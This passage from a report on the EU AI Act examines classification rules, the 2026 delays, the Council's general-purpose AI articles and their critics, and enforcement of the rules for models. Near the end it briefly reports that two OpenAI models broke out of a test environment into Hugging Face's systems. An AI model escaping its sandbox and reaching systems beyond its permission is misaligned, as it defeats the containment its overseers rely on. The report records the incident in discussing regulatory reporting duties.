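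In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had used the study's numbers in a similar way to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of CEPS, who had co-written the study, replied that the think tank had applied the costs of high-risk systems to all AI, although they expected only 5 to 15% of systems to be high-risk. They added that their estimate of the extra cost per system applied to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. Both objections also apply to DIGITALEUROPE's statement, which came more than a year after their reply.

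A small company building its first high-risk system from scratch could still plausibly face a bill of this size. The Council text excused only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, from the quality management duty, so DIGITALEUROPE's 50-person firm would have had to pay. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized firms meet a simplified version of the duty.

### The final tests and the delay

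The 2024 Act drops the list of techniques from the definition and stays close to the OECD's wording, as BusinessEurope had wanted. To count as AI, a system must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 still excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, so a version of SyRI with hand-written rules could still fall outside the Act.

The rights groups did better on Article 6(3). "Purely accessory" is gone, and a provider can now claim the exemption only if its system does at least one of four things:

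- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that people will make.

Even then, a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. This turns the Council's "typically" into a firm rule and makes the CV-ranking tool high-risk. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, after missing a February deadline. The guidelines treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes them as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so a ranking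 tool is high-risk even if the recruiter can ignore its ranking.

Providers still classify their own systems, but they must document the assessment and register any system they consider exempt in the EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing that registration in November 2025, but Parliament and the Council kept it, though providers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons.

None of this binds companies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 and delayed the authorisation rule for police searches of recorded footage. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt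 unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by citing the lack of technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

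More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Some critics of the Act wanted lighter duties as well as more time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". "Cosmetic" is too harsh for the changes affecting machinery makers and small firms, but fair for most large providers of Annex III systems, whose duties are much the same as before. Rights groups opposed the Omnibus as a rollback of protections they had only just won. In November 2026 civil-society organisations were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

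## Why were the general-purpose AI rules criticised from both sides?

Most of the Act's rules depend on what an AI system is for, but a general-purpose system has no single use. The Commission's proposal had no rules for such systems. The Council added three articles on them, and industry associations complained that these regulated products before anyone had put them to a risky use. The Future of Life Institute, ALLAI and Mozilla wanted large developers to take more responsibility. The wording gave both sides grounds for criticism, because Article 4b applied very broadly and Article 4c allowed an exception to it.

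### What Articles 4a to 4c required

The Council's definition of general purpose AI includes open-source software. Under Article 4a, a provider has the same duties whether it sells a finished system or a pre-trained model, and whether or not the customer fine-tunes it (trains it further on the customer's data).

Under Article 4b, the provider of a general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as part of one, must meet the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, training data, documentation and human oversight. Where these refer to a system's intended purpose, the provider must consider its possible high-risk uses instead. The provider must also register the system, monitor it after release and keep the technical documentation for ten years, but does not need a quality management system.

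Providers assess their own compliance by checking their documentation and development process against the requirements. No outside body has to approve the system.

These requirements would apply only once the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI in an implementing act, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The Council of the EU said this procedure would let member states "keep the final say". Parliament would have had no vote. Regardless of the implementing act, providers would have to give companies building high-risk systems on their products the information needed to comply, while protecting trade secrets.

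Article 4c removes all of these duties if the provider has "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or accompanying information. The provider must make this exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion fails if the provider has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detects or hears about misuse must take proportionate measures to prevent further misuse.

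### A language model in a recruitment tool

Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a brief on the October draft, describes an employer that uses a language model to summarise job applicants' writing samples. The employer pays an AI company for online access to the model and fine-tunes it on earlier applicants' samples. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, and the exemption for "purely accessory" outputs would hardly apply to a summary that recruiters read instead of the sample.

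If the AI company has not excluded high-risk uses, both companies have duties. Article 23a makes the employer a provider because it has put the model to a high-risk use, so the employer must test the summaries and make human oversight possible. The AI company must document the model and examine its training data. Neither could do all of this alone, because the employer cannot see the original training data, and the AI company cannot see the fine-tuning data and may not know what the summaries are for.

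If the AI company's terms rule out every high-risk use, Article 4b no longer applies to it, and the employer loses its right to information. An employer that uses the model for a high-risk purpose anyway is still responsible for the resulting system, but cannot document the model inside it. A careful employer would look for another supplier, but a careless one might use the model regardless. Article 4c does not require the AI company to check for such use, only to act if it finds out.

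Critics thought the exclusion would be easy to use. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), a letter to Parliament's negotiators, called it a "boilerplate legal disclaimer". Brakel and Uuk wrote that providers could rely on it even if "fully aware" that their systems presented a significant risk. Both descriptions understate the conditions. On a strict reading, the exclusion would not cover the products the critics had in mind, because the developer of a popular language model could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect employers to screen applicants with it. But the critics were right that the clause invited abuse, since the developer would be the first judge of its own good faith and a regulator would have to show what the developer had reason to expect.

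### Duties before anyone has chosen a use

In a joint statement on 27 September, BSA (2022) and nine other associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" duties on low-risk AI, harm open-source development and slow AI uptake. The statement was about earlier drafts, but according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, the provisions did not change between late September and adoption.

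According to Tech Monitor, the associations gave the example of a tool that extracts information from documents ranging from university transcripts to government forms. They said its developer would have to assess the risks in many sectors in advance and then monitor the tool continuously, which might conflict with data protection law.

The associations were right about how far Article 4b reached. It would probably cover a general-purpose tool that a university could use in admissions, which is a high-risk use, even if every customer used the tool to file invoices. BusinessEurope had grounds to say that this "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", since the duties would depend on what a system could do rather than how it was used.

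"Virtually impossible" is an overstatement. Article 9 limits risk management to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving technical information, and the Commission had to take technical feasibility into account when adapting the requirements. The developer could also rule out high-risk uses, and this would be more credible than if the maker of a popular chatbot did so. Adam Leon Smith, an industry representative on AI standards, told Tech Monitor that this would take "an extra line or two" in a product's legal documentation. He was responding to industry's fears about the burden, but Mozilla disliked how easy this was.

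Leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act would have placed all the duties on the company adapting a model to a high-risk use, as Mozilla pointed out about the Commission's proposal. That would have suited the companies developing large models better than the many smaller firms that buy access to those models.

BusinessEurope feared that Europe would be "cut off" from general-purpose AI in high-risk areas, which could have happened if developers had excluded high-risk uses to avoid the Act. Dropping the rules would have removed their incentive to do so, but the employer in Mozilla's example would still have lacked the documents it needed.

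### Open source

Brookings (2022), an American think tank, had already warned in August that the Council's plans would create legal liability for open-source models and undermine their development. BusinessEurope called the effect on open source "unknown".

Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, responded to the adopted text in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022). It said that the Council had applied many high-risk requirements to "all GPAI services". This overlooks the exclusion in Article 4c, but Creative Commons was right that open-source developers have little control over how others use their work. Unlike a company that rents out access to a model, a developer who has published one for download cannot cut off an employer that misuses it. Article 4c would therefore have been easier for commercial services to rely on than for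 volunteer projects, which had the fewest resources to comply with Article 4b.

Creative Commons wanted the rules to require open-source developers only to provide information that helps others comply. Mozilla proposed a similar exemption for models released non-commercially, as long as the necessary information was available. That information would solve the employer's documentation problem but would not make a biased model fairer to applicants. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, accepted that open source has risks too, saying "People generate messed-up things" at a debate Mozilla hosted on 29 November (Mozilla, 2022).

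### Contracts and Bitkom's amendments

DIGITALEUROPE's request to let companies divide responsibilities by contract makes sense for companies of similar size, because they know best who holds which information. But a small software firm would probably have to accept whatever terms a large AI company offered, and the job applicants would have no say in the contract.

Bitkom opposed any rules on general-purpose AI in the Act but proposed amendments in case they stayed. The table compares the main amendments with the adopted text.

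| Issue | Council text | Bitkom's version |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the implementing act | Commission considers technical feasibility and the market | Adds an impact assessment and regular consultation |
| Who meets the requirements | Provider of the general-purpose system | Whoever can best control the risk, if necessary by contract |
| What the developer must exclude | All high-risk uses | Reasonably foreseeable high-risk uses |
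| When the exclusion fails | Developer has sufficient reasons to think the system may be misused | Developer promotes the system for high-risk uses |
| Exceptions for individual customers | None | Developer may permit a specific high-risk use if the customer agrees in writing to take on its duties |

The change to the good-faith test would have made the most difference. With it, an AI company could have kept its exemption even if it expected hundreds of employers to screen applicants with its model, as long as it did not promote the model for that purpose. The company would have had to respond to misuse it learned of, but Bitkom suggested that notifying the customer might be enough.

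Bitkom's proposed exception for individual customers had some merit, because it would have required the developer to hand over all essential information. But the customer would also have taken on duties it could not easily fulfil, such as examining the original training data.

Bitkom's proposal for an impact assessment, which BusinessEurope also wanted, was more reasonable. The Council had promised a "detailed impact assessment" in its note to ministers, but Article 4b did not require one. Bitkom's amendment would have made the promise binding.

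Bitkom also objected to leaving the requirements to an implementing act, because it thought such a central question belonged in the legislative process. The Future of Life Institute agreed with industry on this point. Brakel and Uuk wanted the rules in the law itself and feared that an implementing act would delay them. The Commission's 18-month deadline fell well within the three years that companies would have had to prepare, so delay was not inevitable.

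The Council had a good reason to leave room for technical changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 12 days after the ambassadors settled the text, and detailed rules written that autumn would soon have been out of date. But Bitkom was right that deciding who must do what is a political question as well as a technical one, and companies could not plan for requirements that did not yet exist.

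### The case for stricter rules

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) had set out a tougher version of Articles 4a to 4c in May, before the Council settled its own. It would have required developers to:

- meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the others as far as possible;
- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse and keep looking for new risks;
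- have an independent body assess their quality management system and technical documentation before release.

Developers that ruled out high-risk uses were not exempt. The institute mainly argued that one flaw in a widely used model can spread to many products. If a language model is biased against Muslims, for example, every recruitment tool built on it may inherit the bias. Fixing the model once is cheaper than having each employer find and correct the problem.

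Brakel and Uuk repeated the demand for outside assessment in July 2023 and asked lawmakers to delete Article 4c. They also wanted developers to ask customers how they planned to use a model and to check on them regularly. This would have closed an important gap in the Council text, which required developers to act on misuse but not to look for it. However, they preferred the Council's single category of general-purpose AI to Parliament's separate rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. They feared that developers might avoid the stricter category by stopping European companies from building on their models.

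Outside assessment would have been a better safeguard than self-assessment. But an assessor could not have told from a developer's paperwork how well the model would summarise job applications, so the employer would still have needed to test that.

ALLAI wanted general-purpose systems to meet at least the same standard as other high-risk systems whenever a high-risk use was reasonably foreseeable. Muller (2023), in *General Purpose AI*, reviewed each requirement and found only a few elements that developers would struggle to meet without knowing how customers would use their systems. One was the rule that two people must verify a biometric match. Other requirements, such as automatic logging, would be difficult or impossible for customers to add if the developer had not built them in.

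This is a good but incomplete answer to the associations' claim that the duties were virtually impossible. Muller deliberately considered only whether developers were worse placed than others to meet the requirements, not whether anyone could meet them. The brief says that developers could "easily" comply with the general rule that training data be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, but that is hard to believe when the data is text collected from across the internet.

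Muller also accepted that general-purpose systems might always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even in low-risk uses, and argued that this would improve their quality. Muller thereby conceded industry's main point about the risk-based approach. Whether the gain in quality justifies the compliance costs depends on how many low-risk products would bear them. The case for the requirements is stronger for a model used in thousands of products than for a small company's document reader.

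Most of the argument in 2022 was about companies building products on somebody else's model, but millions of people were soon using ChatGPT directly, a situation the Council text barely addressed. Muller noted that ChatGPT had falsely claimed that an Australian mayor had been in prison for bribery. Article 4b would have done little about such a claim because it dealt only with possible high-risk uses. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to assess foreseeable misuse more generally would have suited products like ChatGPT better.

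### From systems to models

In June 2023 Parliament proposed putting duties for foundation models directly in the law, to apply whatever the models' eventual use. Some companies then found the Council's approach more attractive. In October Google praised the Council's focus on how people use a system in a paper it circulated, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. But Google wanted to regulate general-purpose AI only when someone deployed it in a high-risk use, while Article 4b of the Council's text covered systems that could be used that way. A coalition of 15 associations led by CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, made a similar demand that autumn.

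Google also opposed compulsory outside testing and rules for models above a certain size. It argued that the computing power used in training was a poor measure of risk, because two models of the same size could differ greatly in how carefully their developers had tested them. It preferred a code of practice written with industry.

By late November the Council of the EU was considering a compromise that would impose duties on all general-purpose models and further duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning risk to society as a whole. The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The final Act lowered this threshold to 10^25, which covers more models. A provider can still argue that its model does not present systemic risks.

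The 2024 Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation and information duties. The Future of Life Institute had wanted developers to get an outside body's approval before release. The Act does not require this, but the Commission can evaluate models itself.

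The employer in Mozilla's example is better off under these rules. If it builds its own recruitment tool on the model, the AI company must give it documentation, even if the company forbids high-risk uses. However, Article 25 keeps a small part of Article 4c. A provider that has clearly ruled out turning its finished AI system into a high-risk one need not help a customer do so.

The duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*). Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply while standards bodies work on technical standards (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*). The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now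 inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain.

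The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety, copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).
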